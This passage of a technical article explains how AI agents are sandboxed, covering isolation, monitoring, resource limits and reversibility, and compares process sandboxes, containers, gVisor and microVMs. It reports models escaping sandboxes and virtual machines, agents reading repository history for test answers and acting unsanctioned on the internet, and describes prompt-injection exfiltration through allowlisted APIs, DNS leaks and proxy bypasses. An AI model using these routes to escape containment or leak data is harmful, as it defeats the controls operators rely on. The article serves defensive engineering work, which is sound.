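# The four properties of an AI sandbox: isolation, monitoring, resource limits and reversibility

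## What a sandbox for an AI agent is, and what the four properties mean

A sandbox is an environment that limits what a program running in it can reach, consume and change. Programmers have long used sandboxes to run code they don't trust, such as downloaded software or suspected malware. More recently they have begun using them to run AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that write commands, run them and act on the results. How well a sandbox contains an agent depends on four properties: isolation, monitoring, resource limits and reversibility.

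AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation*, a guide for software developers, treats a sandbox as a contract about one run of a program. The contract covers what the program may observe, consume and affect, which components enforce those limits, and what could happen if one of those components fails. A sandbox doesn't make the code inside it safe, but the same contract applies whether the program is malicious, buggy or fine, so whoever writes it doesn't have to know in advance which it will be.

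### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a shell (a program that executes typed commands) or a browser and reading the results. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop. An ordinary program around the model, called the runtime, gathers the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and any stored memory into a list of messages and sends the list to the model. If the text the model returns has the form of a tool call, the runtime parses it, runs the tool, appends the output to the list and sends the list back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches a maximum number of steps.

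For example, a developer might ask a coding agent to fix the failing tests in a company's repository, the store of a project's source code and its history. The model proposes the command that runs the tests, and the runtime executes it and adds the error messages to the list. The model then proposes commands to open a file, change a line, install a missing package (a bundle of other people's code, downloaded from a package server) and run the tests again. Nobody wrote that sequence of commands beforehand, and another run on the same repository might produce a different one.

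The model never executes anything itself. It proposes a call and the runtime carries it out, and AI Engineer points out that the builder can put a check between these two steps. This check is useful but not sufficient. When the model proposes running a script, the runtime receives only a one-line command, but the script can do whatever the machine permits. Installing a package can execute the package author's code before the tests start. Something therefore has to limit what the code can do while it runs. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* shows how the British government's AI Security Institute does this when it tests models. The testing framework stays outside the sandbox and sends in the commands the model requests, so only the tool calls run inside.

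### Three sources of harm

*How we contain Claude across products*, an account by engineers at Claude's developer, Anthropic, sorts the risks to agents by their source.

Harm can start with a malicious or careless user. For example, a careless developer might tell a coding agent to run a clean-up command without understanding that the command also deletes a shared folder.

A model can take a harmful step that no one requested. For example, a coding agent that fails to repair a test might find a database password in a configuration file and use it to fetch real customer records as test data. Anthropic has seen comparable behavior in its own models. Claude has escaped a sandbox to finish a task and has searched a repository's history for the answers to a coding test. In Anthropic's experience, better models misread situations less often, but they are also better at finding routes around restrictions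 that nobody thought to write down.

It can also start with an outside attacker, who plants a sentence in a package's documentation that instructs any agent reading it to send the company's keys to an outside address. This is called prompt injection, and it works because the loop puts the planted sentence in the same list as the developer's request. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used general-purpose agents and found that all of them put trusted and untrusted material into one shared context.

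Real incidents can mix these. In February 2026, a researcher on an internal exercise at Anthropic tricked an employee into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt contained routine set-up steps along with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and post them to an external address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 tries. The attacker played an outsider, but the instructions came from the legitimate user, so the model's defences had nothing anomalous to detect.

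Defences in the model do help elsewhere. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapted to earlier failures. A separate classifier caught roughly 83% of the actions in which Claude Code overstepped its task. These are Anthropic's figures for its own products, and even so the company concludes that protection in the model isn't enough on its own. An attacker can often try again, and the classifier missed about 17% of overreaching actions, which is a lot for an agent that works unattended all day.

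A restriction outside the model doesn't need to identify the source of the trouble. If the keys never enter the sandbox, the careless developer, the over-resourceful model and the attacker can't leak them from there. But a sandbox restricts only what crosses its edge. The coding agent's repair is supposed to leave the sandbox, and if a reviewer misses a subtle fault in the repair, the fault leaves with it.

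### Kernel, process, container and virtual machine

A sandbox's host is the machine and operating system it runs on. The core of the operating system is the kernel, the program that controls the hardware. Other programs run as processes. Each process normally has private memory, but it needs the kernel to open a file, start another process or send data over the network. The kernel grants or refuses each request based on the process's permissions.

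A new process normally inherits those permissions from its parent, the process that started it, along with any files and connections the parent left open. So a process can have its own memory and still have its parent's permissions. If a developer starts the coding agent from her own login and adds no further restrictions, the agent's test runner can read whatever she can read.

A container is a group of processes that has its own view of files and the network but shares the host's kernel. From inside, it looks like a separate computer, but the host's kernel still handles its requests, such as opening a file, so a flaw in that kernel can expose the host. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor sits between that kernel and the real hardware. Code that takes over the virtual machine's kernel does not automatically control the host, although the hypervisor and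 the simulated devices can also have flaws. A microVM is a small virtual machine built to start quickly.

### The four properties

The coding agent needs a copy of one repository, a shell, and packages from a server outside the sandbox. It doesn't need production data (the live records of real customers), the keys to the company's other systems, or other teams' code. The packages pose a risk because downloading them requires a connection to the outside, which may also let data out.

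A sandbox is isolated to the extent that the agent can reach only the files, processes, networks and credentials that its operators granted. For the coding agent, that means the one repository and the package server. Credentials are included because a password to the production database extends the agent's reach just as a network connection does.

Monitoring concerns what the agent's operators can see. A system that the agent cannot alter must record and examine its actions, and someone or something must be able to stop the agent. The definition includes the power to stop it because a perfect log of the coding agent copying customer records is evidence for an investigation, but doesn't reduce the harm if no one can act on it at the time.

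Resource limits are enforced ceilings on what an agent can use. They can cover compute, memory, storage, time, tokens (the units of text in which providers bill for model use), money, requests and the number of agents. A coding agent that reruns a slow test suite all weekend, or starts fifty copies of itself to try fifty repairs, can run up a bill and overload a server without ever touching a forbidden file, so isolation alone would not stop it.

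Reversibility means that the sandbox's operators can return the state the agent changed to a known earlier state. If the agent wrecks its copy of the repository, they can discard the copy and start again from the original. But they can't take back a key that has already reached a stranger, so reversibility depends heavily on what isolation let through.

### Where the ideas come from

Most of this is older than language models. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) was written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Earlier defences had tried to keep outsiders away from the machine. Anderson's panel considered a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could write and run programs, much like an agent with a shell.

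The panel's answer was the reference monitor, in which a mechanism checks every reference a program makes to another program, to data or to a device against a list of what the program's user may do, such as read, write or execute. Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for complete analysis and testing. A Honeywell system of the day fell short of these requirements. Its hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory but suspended this check while most of the operating system's own code ran on the user's behalf. Even if the operating system itself counted as the mechanism, it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

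The same test is useful for agents. If the coding agent's only protection is an instruction not to read the keys folder, that protection fails all three requirements, because later text in the message list can override the instruction, nothing forces the model to consult it before each action, and no one can test a large model completely. Pirch and colleagues make a related criticism of many current agents, whose security policies are natural-language instructions or checks inside the same program they are meant to restrain.

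A reference monitor can stop a program from reading data it has no right to, but a program can also leak data it needs for its job. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) used the term "confinement problem" for the task of preventing a program from passing such data to anyone but its caller. He noted that a program that leaks generally leaves no sign of it, whereas one that does its work badly leaves evidence in its output.

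Lampson observed that forbidding a program to call any other program would be enough to confine it. He also thought this rule quite impractical, since even routine requests to the operating system can carry information. His list of leaks included files, messages, memory kept from one call to the next, the bill for the program's services, and the program's effect on the speed of the machine, which another program could observe. For channels of this last kind, he suggested limiting how much information they could carry, which is less demanding than closing them. The coding agent is in the same position. It must read the source code to repair it and contact a package server to install anything, so total isolation would prevent it from doing its work as well as from leaking information.

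Writers on advanced AI have considered how to contain more capable programs. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, analysed an "Oracle AI", which acts in the world only by answering questions, and found that containing even this system presents considerable challenges. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, examined how to test artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems about as capable as people across most cognitive tasks. They noted that the tests needed to show whether such a system is safe to test may themselves be unsafe. They argued that disconnecting the machine from every network does not solve this problem, because the system could still falsify the test data or alter the hardware. This is a good reason to treat isolation as one of several properties of a sandbox.

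The follow-up, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017), ranks containment measures by how much they burden researchers. Heavy containment might allow the system only a few yes-or-no answers. Light containment relies on virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes, which are roughly what today's agent products use. The paper describes light measures as unlikely to be enough for a superintelligent system, and all containment as a tool for testing and development rather than a long-term solution.

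### Other ways of dividing the subject

The list of four is a convention, and other writers divide the subject differently. UK AISI classifies isolation along three axes: tooling (which tools the model may use, and whether it may execute code), host (whether it can escape to or compromise the host system) and network (what it can contact outside). All three are parts of the question of what the agent can reach. The six requirements in the 2016 paper by Babcock and colleagues fall under three of the four properties. AI Engineer treats whose authority the program acts under as a separate question.

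| Item in another list | Source | Place among the four properties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tooling, host and network isolation | UK AISI | Isolation |
| No unintended channels; no contact between tests | Babcock and colleagues | Isolation |
| Trustworthy logs; checks that shut the system down | Babcock and colleagues | Monitoring |
| Runs that researchers can repeat exactly | Babcock and colleagues | Monitoring, with a known starting state from reversibility |
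| Secure reset of the hardware | Babcock and colleagues | Reversibility |
| Limits on consumption | AI Engineer | Resource limits |
| Credentials and authority | AI Engineer | Isolation |
| Governance | Anthropic | Mostly outside the sandbox; partly monitoring |

Governance fits the four properties least well. Anthropic's account of containment leaves it out and refers readers to separate standards and government guidance. Even with a container or virtual machine in place, someone has to decide which repository the coding agent may see, who receives the alarm at night and who may raise the spending limit. Monitoring comes closest to covering governance, because its definition requires someone or something with the power to stop the agent.

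Babcock and colleagues did not include resource limits among their six requirements in 2016, probably because they pictured researchers testing an experimental system on their own hardware, where overuse would be a nuisance. A company has more reason to limit usage when it pays by the token for a coding agent that can start other agents.

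## Isolating the agent's code and files

The boundaries around an agent's code differ mainly in which kernel receives the code's system calls, such as requests to open a file, and how much of the host can be reached through that kernel.

### Process sandboxes

A process sandbox runs the agent's code on the host's own kernel, which refuses some of the code's requests. On macOS, Seatbelt checks a process's actions against a written policy. On Linux, builders combine several tools. Landlock limits which files a process may read or write and which network ports it may use. seccomp filters system calls by type, so that a process can't make certain requests to the kernel. bubblewrap starts a process with a reduced view of the machine, which can leave out most of the developer's folders.

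The sandboxed code still shares the host's kernel with everything else running there, and it is on the same machine as the developer's editor, keys and background services. It can escape if a permitted system call can trigger a kernel flaw, if the policy allows too much access, or if a program outside the sandbox carries out its requests.

A policy that starts by permitting everything is likely to have gaps. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, a series from the company Pillar Security (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), describes one in Google's coding tool Antigravity. Its Seatbelt policy allowed every action except those on a list, and the list omitted some macOS features through which code could run outside the sandbox. A policy that forbids everything except what is on a list is safer because a forgotten entry breaks the agent's build, so somebody notices the mistake.

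Wang and Zheng (2026) combine Landlock and seccomp in this stricter way in *Sandlock*. All ten of their checks gave the result the policy required, including a blocked read outside the granted folders and a refused connection to an unlisted address. The checks show that the rules work, but none of them attacked the kernel, which Wang and Zheng assume to be sound. They recommend a microVM for hostile code from many customers on one machine.

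Process sandboxes are hard to rank precisely against containers and microVMs. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) accepts that containers isolate less well than microVMs but leaves open where Seatbelt, a process sandbox, ranks, because it shares the host's kernel yet can apply a very strict policy. A strict process sandbox may well contain an agent that could escape a carelessly configured container.

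### Containers and gVisor

A kernel feature called namespaces gives a container its own view of files, network and processes, so the coding agent can install packages there without changing anything on the developer's machine. But code can escape through a flaw in the shared kernel, a flaw in the runtime (the privileged program that sets the container up), or a configuration that gives the container too many permissions. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents on the container-management system Kubernetes, rejects plain containers for agent-generated code because a single kernel flaw is enough for an escape.

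gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the container and the host. Its main part, Sentry, is an ordinary program that handles most of the container's system calls itself, while a second program, Gofer, passes file requests on to the host. The agent's code would normally have to take over Sentry first and then find a flaw in whatever Sentry and Gofer can still reach. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation below that of a virtual machine because the host still handles some of the calls. There is also a practical drawback. Sentry imitates Linux, and build tools that depend on fine details of the real kernel may run slowly or not at all.

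### MicroVMs and full virtual machines

A microVM runs a real Linux kernel, and the processor's virtualization hardware helps the hypervisor keep that kernel out of the host's memory. Kata Containers runs each container in a microVM. Firecracker, which Amazon uses to run its customers' code, simulates only a few devices. *Tracekit Box* (2026), an agent sandbox, gives the small number of devices as one reason for building on Firecracker, since each device is host software that the agent's code can send data to.

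Even an agent that controls the microVM's kernel can escape only through a flaw in the hypervisor, in a simulated device or in something the microVM shares with the host. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that runs each coding agent in its own microVM and can therefore give the agent administrator rights inside it.

A full virtual machine uses the same boundary with a complete operating system and usually more simulated devices, so it isn't inherently stronger. Running it on a separate machine that holds nothing of value makes the isolation stronger in practice.

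Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) points out that something always crosses the boundary of a useful virtual machine, because it has to share resources with its host and people want to see its screen, move files in and out and usually give it some network access. In the security company's own test, reported in SC Media's *AI agent repeatedly escapes virtual machine in security test*, a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from a virtual machine and found another way out after an update to the host. The model was specialized in security work, and its task was to escape. Even so, builders can no longer rely on a virtual machine alone. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) pairs the agent's virtual machine with a second one that enforces the policy.

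### SandboxEscapeBench

The evidence about containers is better. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) tested how often models escape a container with a known weakness. Its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, appeared in March 2026 with 18 scenarios in three layers. Four involve orchestration, the software that starts and manages containers across many machines. Eight involve the runtime and its settings, and six involve the kernel.

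The researchers needed a sandbox that could fail safely, so they ran each container inside a virtual machine. They put a file with a secret text in the virtual machine's file system, outside the container. A model that could report the text had left the container but was still inside the virtual machine. The researchers gave the model a shell and the goal of escaping, but didn't tell it which weakness they had planted.

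Experts rated the scenarios from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need to solve them. Levels 1 and 2 are mostly configuration mistakes, such as a container with full privileges, a writable folder from the host, or access to the service that controls the other containers. Large models usually escaped from these. Level 3 consists mainly of published flaws in the runtime or the kernel, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at this level. No model solved any of the five scenarios at levels 4 and 5. Two of those scenarios involve difficult kernel flaws, and three involve orchestration.

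During development, models also found four ways out that the designers hadn't intended. Two relied on default login details for the virtual machine, and two used a kernel flaw other than the planted one. These designers were specialists building a test of escapes, so a company setting up its first agent sandbox will probably leave more gaps than they did.

The benchmark measures the chance of escape when a weakness exists and nobody is watching, but not the chance that a carefully configured and updated container has a weakness.

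The benchmark's reassuring result on hard kernel flaws no longer holds. Marchand and colleagues later tested newer models with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, compared with the original limit of 2.5 million. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every scenario at least once. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding after the model's own attack. In July, agents in an OpenAI evaluation used a published kernel flaw in a real incident. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, an accessible summary of the benchmark, gives only the first results, including that no model solved the hardest scenarios.

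Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove privileges that the code doesn't need.

### What the boundaries cost

The published measurements come from different machines and workloads, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Wang and Zheng timed a one-line command and a database on a workstation. Khan (2026), in *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance*, timed Docker containers on cloud servers and a Mac. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports gVisor figures from a deployment of healthcare agents, and *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026) compares container systems on an Arm platform for confidential computing. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*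 (2026) measures how long several kinds of infrastructure take to start a fresh environment for a coding agent.

| Boundary | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| Process sandbox | About 5 ms to start; database as fast as without a sandbox (Wang and Zheng) |
| Container | About 0.6 s to start from a solid-state disk and 1.2 s from a hard disk (Khan); database at about 76% of full speed (Wang and Zheng) |
| gVisor | 2–5 ms more for each new connection; 20–40% overhead when reading files in sequence (*Caging the Agents*) |
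| MicroVM | Low hundreds of milliseconds to start with Firecracker (*Tracekit Box*); 6.7 s with Kata on the Arm platform, against 0.4 s for Docker (*Shielded but Lightweight*) |
| Full virtual machine in the cloud | Over 100 times slower to start than the fastest option on light work, but about 1.9 times on the heaviest (*The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*) |

Start-up time matters most when each command gets a new sandbox. An agent may run dozens of commands a minute, and a half-second delay on each is noticeable. If the sandbox lasts for a whole repair, the delay occurs only once. Operators can hide even that delay by keeping a pool of sandboxes already running, as *Containing the Autonomous Operator* proposes. Making the image (the packaged file system from which a container starts) smaller helps much less. Khan found that start-up time varied by only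 2.5% between images of 5 MB and 155 MB.

Slower code execution usually adds little to an agent's total task time, because agents spend most of their time waiting for the model. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), execution inside the container took about 2% of total time, so code that ran 40% slower would lengthen the whole task by less than 1%. The delay would be greater for a coding agent with an hour-long test suite. Containers in the same study used about 50 MB of memory when idle and 200 MB at peak, so a single large server could hold hundreds of them.

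### Anthropic's three designs

Inconvenience may well keep more people from using a sandbox than slowness does. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of the 68 respondents who use coding agents run them in one. He recruited respondents largely through his own contacts and university, so the figure is only a rough indication. But Anthropic also chose its boundaries largely by asking what its users could tolerate and what they could judge for themselves.

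In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. The user doesn't have to approve anything, and the code never runs on the user's machine. The container protects Anthropic's systems and isolates customers from one another. But Claude can't work in the user's own folders, which is acceptable for a chat service but would make a coding agent much less useful.

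Claude Code runs on a developer's computer, where it needs the developer's files and tools. At first it could read freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Developers can usually judge such requests, but they approved about 93% of them and paid less attention as the number of requests grew. Anthropic then added a process sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The sandbox lets Claude Code read files and write within the workspace (the project folder), but blocks network connections by default. Permission prompts fell by 84%.

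That figure measures interruptions. It would also indicate better security if developers looked harder at the remaining prompts, but Anthropic doesn't report whether they did. Another weak point is that a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, so an injected instruction or a tired developer's approval can still let a command run unsandboxed.

Claude Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to know whether a shell command is safe. Anthropic therefore gave it a full virtual machine on the user's computer. The machine can access the folder the user chose and a folder of Claude's settings, while the user's credentials stay in the host's password store. Originally the agent loop also ran inside the machine, and nothing outside could exempt a command from isolation. Because Cowork was unusable if the machine failed to start, Anthropic moved the loop outside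 and kept code execution inside. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal.

In July 2026, according to SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability*, researchers at Accomplish AI used a previously unknown Linux flaw to get the Cowork agent out of its virtual machine on a Mac. *Researchers Walk an AI Agent Out of Its Sandbox* (2026), a security vendor's account, adds that the attack combined the kernel flaw with four gaps in the design. The agent could then read and write files well outside the folder the user had connected. Both accounts are second-hand, but if they are right, the way the product connected the virtual machine to the Mac made the flaw in the virtual machine's kernel serious.

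### What the agent may read and write

A file policy sets which files an agent can read and which it can write. Limiting writes protects the developer's files from damage, while limiting reads protects secrets. Claude Code's sandbox allows broad read access and relies on the blocked network to keep what the agent reads from leaving. Wang and Zheng argue for blocking read access to the rest of the developer's home folder by default, which is safer if someone later opens the network to install a package.

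The host shares a folder with a container or virtual machine by mounting it, which makes the folder appear local from inside. Cowork has three mount modes: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. The last mode prevents an agent from deleting a user's documents, but the agent can still replace their contents with nonsense.

Docker also offers a clone mode for code repositories, in which the host mounts the repository read-only and the agent edits a private copy inside the microVM. The edits reach the developer's machine only when she fetches them. The agent can still read everything in the mounted repository, even files the developer never committed, which often include a file of passwords.

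Path checks can also fail when a folder contains a symbolic link, a small file that points to another location. If the agent may write only in the project folder, and that folder contains a link to the developer's keys, a check of the link's own path will approve a write to the keys. Anthropic warns that the sandbox must follow the link first and check its destination. Code inside the sandbox may also change a path after a supervising program has checked it but before the kernel uses it. Wang and Zheng avoid this by leaving path rules to Landlock, which applies them in the kernel at the moment of access.

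Hard links are harder to handle because a hard link is a second name for the same file, with no target path to follow. Docker warns that if a file in a shared workspace is a hard link to a file elsewhere, the agent can change that other file despite the path policy. Having the agent work on a private copy prevents this.

### Files that trusted programs run later

Besides source code, a project folder holds instructions for the developer's tools, such as which program runs the tests, what the editor does when it opens the project, and which scripts Git, the version-control program, runs before it saves a change. These tools usually run outside the sandbox with all of the developer's permissions, so an agent that can edit their instructions can get code to run on the host without breaking out of the sandbox.

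Cohen and colleagues found seven ways out of the sandboxes of the coding tools Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In four of them, the agent wrote something to the project files that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran. The fifth used a background service for managing containers, which accepted the agent's requests and had more power over the host than the agent did. In the sixth, a tool treated a command as safe because of its name, although some of the command's options could run other programs. The seventh was the gap in Antigravity's Seatbelt policy.

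The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* is therefore a fair headline for most of the cases, but not the last one. The vendors fixed five of the seven. Google downgraded the two Antigravity reports because it considered the flaws difficult to exploit. Pillar sells a product that monitors for this kind of handover, so it has a commercial reason to stress the problem, but the fixes are good evidence that the problem was real.

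A stronger boundary around the code doesn't solve this. If a microVM has a writable mount of the developer's project, the agent can edit the same files as it could from a process sandbox, and the same editor will read them. Docker warns of this with its own direct mounts and lists the files to check before committing, building or opening the project. Git's local scripts need a separate check because they don't appear in the usual diff.

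Builders can make such configuration files read-only or require a person to approve the agent's changes to them. They can also run the helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent. Docker gives each microVM its own copy of the background service, so the agent can build containers without reaching the host's copy.

A repository can also be dangerous before the agent starts working in it. Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code acting on files in a newly opened project before the user had said whether to trust the project. In the simplest case, a project's settings file could name a command that Claude Code would run at startup. Claude Code now reads such files only after the user agrees to trust the project.

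### The choice for the coding agent

The agent that repairs failing tests should run in a new microVM for each repair. Inside the microVM, it should work as an ordinary user in a container with only the privileges the tests need. It should start from a fresh clone of the repository from the company's server, with none of the developer's folders mounted. The clone contains only what the team has committed, so it leaves out uncommitted password files on the developer's disk.

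The main reason is the packages, since the team can't review all of their code in advance. Building an image with every package preinstalled wouldn't reliably avoid the problem. *Readie* (2026) draws on 6,833 recorded agent sessions and finds that agents keep asking for new packages after their first turn, because they choose each step only after seeing the previous result. Unfamiliar code will therefore keep arriving during the repair, and on a shared kernel one flaw could let it reach the host.

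A process sandbox would start faster than a microVM, but this matters little because the microVM starts only once and a repair takes minutes. A process sandbox is a reasonable choice when a developer is at the keyboard and trusts the project. If the available servers can't run virtual machines, gVisor is the best substitute, provided the team first checks that its build tools work under gVisor.

The operators still have to install security updates on the host promptly, and the host should hold no keys to other systems, since models have now escaped from virtual machines too. The finished repair should leave the sandbox as a proposed change. A reviewer should check test settings and build files as carefully as the source code, and the company's servers should run the changed tests in another sandbox before anyone runs them on a laptop. The agent could still send the source code out over the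 connection it uses to fetch packages, so that connection needs its own rules.

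## Controlling the network, credentials and shared services

An agent in a well-built microVM can still send a company's source code to a stranger if the microVM has an open internet connection. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written by its AI security testers, requires network control but only recommends a separate kernel. That order makes sense because an attacker can use an open connection without finding the software flaw needed to get through a kernel.

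A builder can give the sandbox no network access, a fixed offline copy of what the agent needs, access to a list of permitted destinations, or full internet access.

### No network, or an offline copy

Without a network connection, an agent can still read and edit files, run programs and test the results, which is enough to analyse a spreadsheet or repair code whose packages are already installed. If the agent loop runs inside the sandbox, it needs a connection to the model's provider but nowhere else. Running the loop outside and sending commands in removes that need. The Kubernetes design in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* normally gives code sandboxes no outside connection and requires approval for tasks that need the internet.

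If a task needs outside material that someone can collect beforehand, an offline copy lets the agent work without network access. The cloud version of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works this way by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, set-up scripts install packages over the network before the agent starts work offline. Codex also removes the secrets used in set-up before the agent starts, so the agent never holds them. However, the packages' own installation scripts may be able to read those secrets, and could send them out because the network is open during set-up. Any key used during set-up should therefore give access to very little.

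Similarly, Codex normally answers web searches from an index that OpenAI maintains, without fetching live pages. This keeps the agent's request from reaching a site's owner, who might be an attacker trying to collect data. OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted, since an indexed page can contain planted instructions.

An offline copy suits a repository with a complete list of its packages, or a benchmark in which every attempt should start with the same material. It suits the test-repairing agent less well, because recorded sessions show that agents keep requesting new packages after they start.

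### Making a proxy the only way out

An egress allowlist names the outside destinations the sandbox may connect to. A proxy usually enforces it by forwarding only requests to those destinations. This is enough for installing packages, reading documentation on known sites or using one particular online service. The hard part is making sure the agent can't bypass the proxy.

simedw (2026), in *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, describes how an engineer at the AI company V7 solved this. The simplest method is to set environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start, to the proxy's address. Most programs comply, but a few lines of code can open a direct connection and ignore them.

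A private Docker network is better because only the proxy connects to the outside. But Docker still answered DNS queries, which translate names such as example.com into numerical addresses, and an agent can leak data by putting it into the names it looks up. The sandbox could also reach other services on the proxy's machine, and the usual firewall rules didn't cover IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses.

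The production version uses firewall rules outside the container that drop all traffic except connections to the proxy's address and port. DNS and IPv6 are off. The environment variables remain only so that ordinary programs can find the proxy.

A permitted domain name can point to an internal address, including the one that gives machines on Amazon's cloud temporary credentials. To prevent this, simedw's proxy looks up names itself, rejects private addresses and connects only to the address it checked. Codex also rejects private addresses, but OpenAI calls its check "best-effort" because the address behind a name could change between the check and the connection. OpenAI recommends further controls at a lower level if an attacker may control the DNS records.

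Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy has to decrypt a request to judge its content. To do this, it presents its own certificates (the files that prove a server's identity), and every programming language's tools have to be configured to trust them. If a tool doesn't accept them, the easy fix is to turn off certificate checks, and simedw warns that agents are very good at finding easy fixes. The agent may then turn off the checks in the code it writes, too.

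### Open access

Some work needs the open internet. A research agent can't list in advance the sites it will read, and an evaluator testing how agents respond to hostile web pages has to let the agents browse.

In July 2026, AISI ran seven models through 122 attempts at simulated hacking exercises. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but the agents could reach the internet. AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report*, counts 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people and organisations. AISI believes that the attempts failed and did no real harm. These were hacking tests with the models' safety filters off, so the rate is a poor guide to how ordinary coding agents behave. The cases do show that a virtual machine can protect its host without protecting the systems an agent can reach over the internet.

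An agent with open network access should have no sensitive data. A builder can have one agent browse without access to private files and pass its findings to a second agent that has the files but no network access. The findings may still contain planted instructions, but the second agent cannot send what it reads over the network.

### An allowlist entry grants every function of the destination

Permission to connect to a site covers every function the site offers. When writing an allowlist, it is therefore more useful to ask what anyone could do at each site than to ask which sites the agent needs, as people tend to do. simedw gives the example of Anthropic's API, which programs use to access the company's models. A firewall rule that allows connections to the API allows every operation on it, with any customer's key.

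When Anthropic released Claude Cowork, its agent for office workers, in January 2026, the agent's virtual machine could reach few outside addresses, but Anthropic's API had to be one of them. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days later by the security company PromptArmor, showed how an attacker could use that access to steal files. In the demonstration, a user connects a folder of confidential property documents and adds a file found online, which contains instructions in text too small and pale to see. When the user asks Cowork to analyse the documents, Claude follows the hidden instructions. It uses a key that the attacker included in them to upload a loan document to the attacker's Anthropic account through Anthropic's file-upload service. Cowork never asks the user for approval.

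PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but a similar attack worked on the more resistant Opus 4.5. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the same weakness in the claude.ai chat service before Cowork existed. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic acknowledged his report but didn't fix the problem.

The proxy worked as designed. It checked the destination, found Anthropic's address on the allowlist and let the upload through. Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist as a grant of capabilities, and admits that permitting its own API meant permitting uploads to any Anthropic account.

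The fix is a new proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API. It passes on only requests that carry the token issued to that machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy inside the machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers. But code that takes over the machine's kernel might be able to interfere with the proxy. A proxy on the host would be harder for the agent to reach, and it could also identify which sandbox sent a request if each had its own connection to it, as in simedw's design.

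Most other network destinations are harder to tie to a session. Lasso Security tested OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, and extracted credentials through services that the default policy allowed. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks* identifies the trusted services as GitHub, the code-hosting site, and npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. Both services are partly meant for publishing, and neither attack needed a conventional software flaw.

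Ready-made lists have the same weakness. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives a preset list of about 70 domains for installing packages. The list includes github.com, azure.com and google.com, where a stranger can open an account and store data. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* says that researchers have demonstrated that data can be leaked through this list.

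OpenAI also lets users restrict Codex to the request types meant for reading. This would stop an upload like the one in the Cowork case, and most package installations should still work. Data can still leak through the address in a read request, which whoever runs the server can see.

### The February exercise

The Cowork attack depended on text that the user couldn't see. In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, the employee pasted the attacker's prompt into Claude Code, which sent the cloud keys to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. All 25 used the same prompt, so the figure measures how reliably one well-written attack worked, not how often attacks succeed in general.

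The instructions came from the user, so the model's defences had nothing to detect. Anthropic says a human contractor would also have followed them. Better training might make Claude more suspicious of requests to send keys anywhere, but some legitimate set-up scripts do something similar.

A network boundary would have blocked the connection, whatever the reason for it, and a file boundary would have kept the keys out of reach. Either would have stopped this attack, but a builder needs both. If the attacker had chosen an address on the allowlist, as in the Cowork case, only the file boundary would have protected the keys. If the attacker had wanted the source code Claude was working on, the file boundary couldn't have helped, because Claude needed to read the code.

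### Keeping keys outside the sandbox

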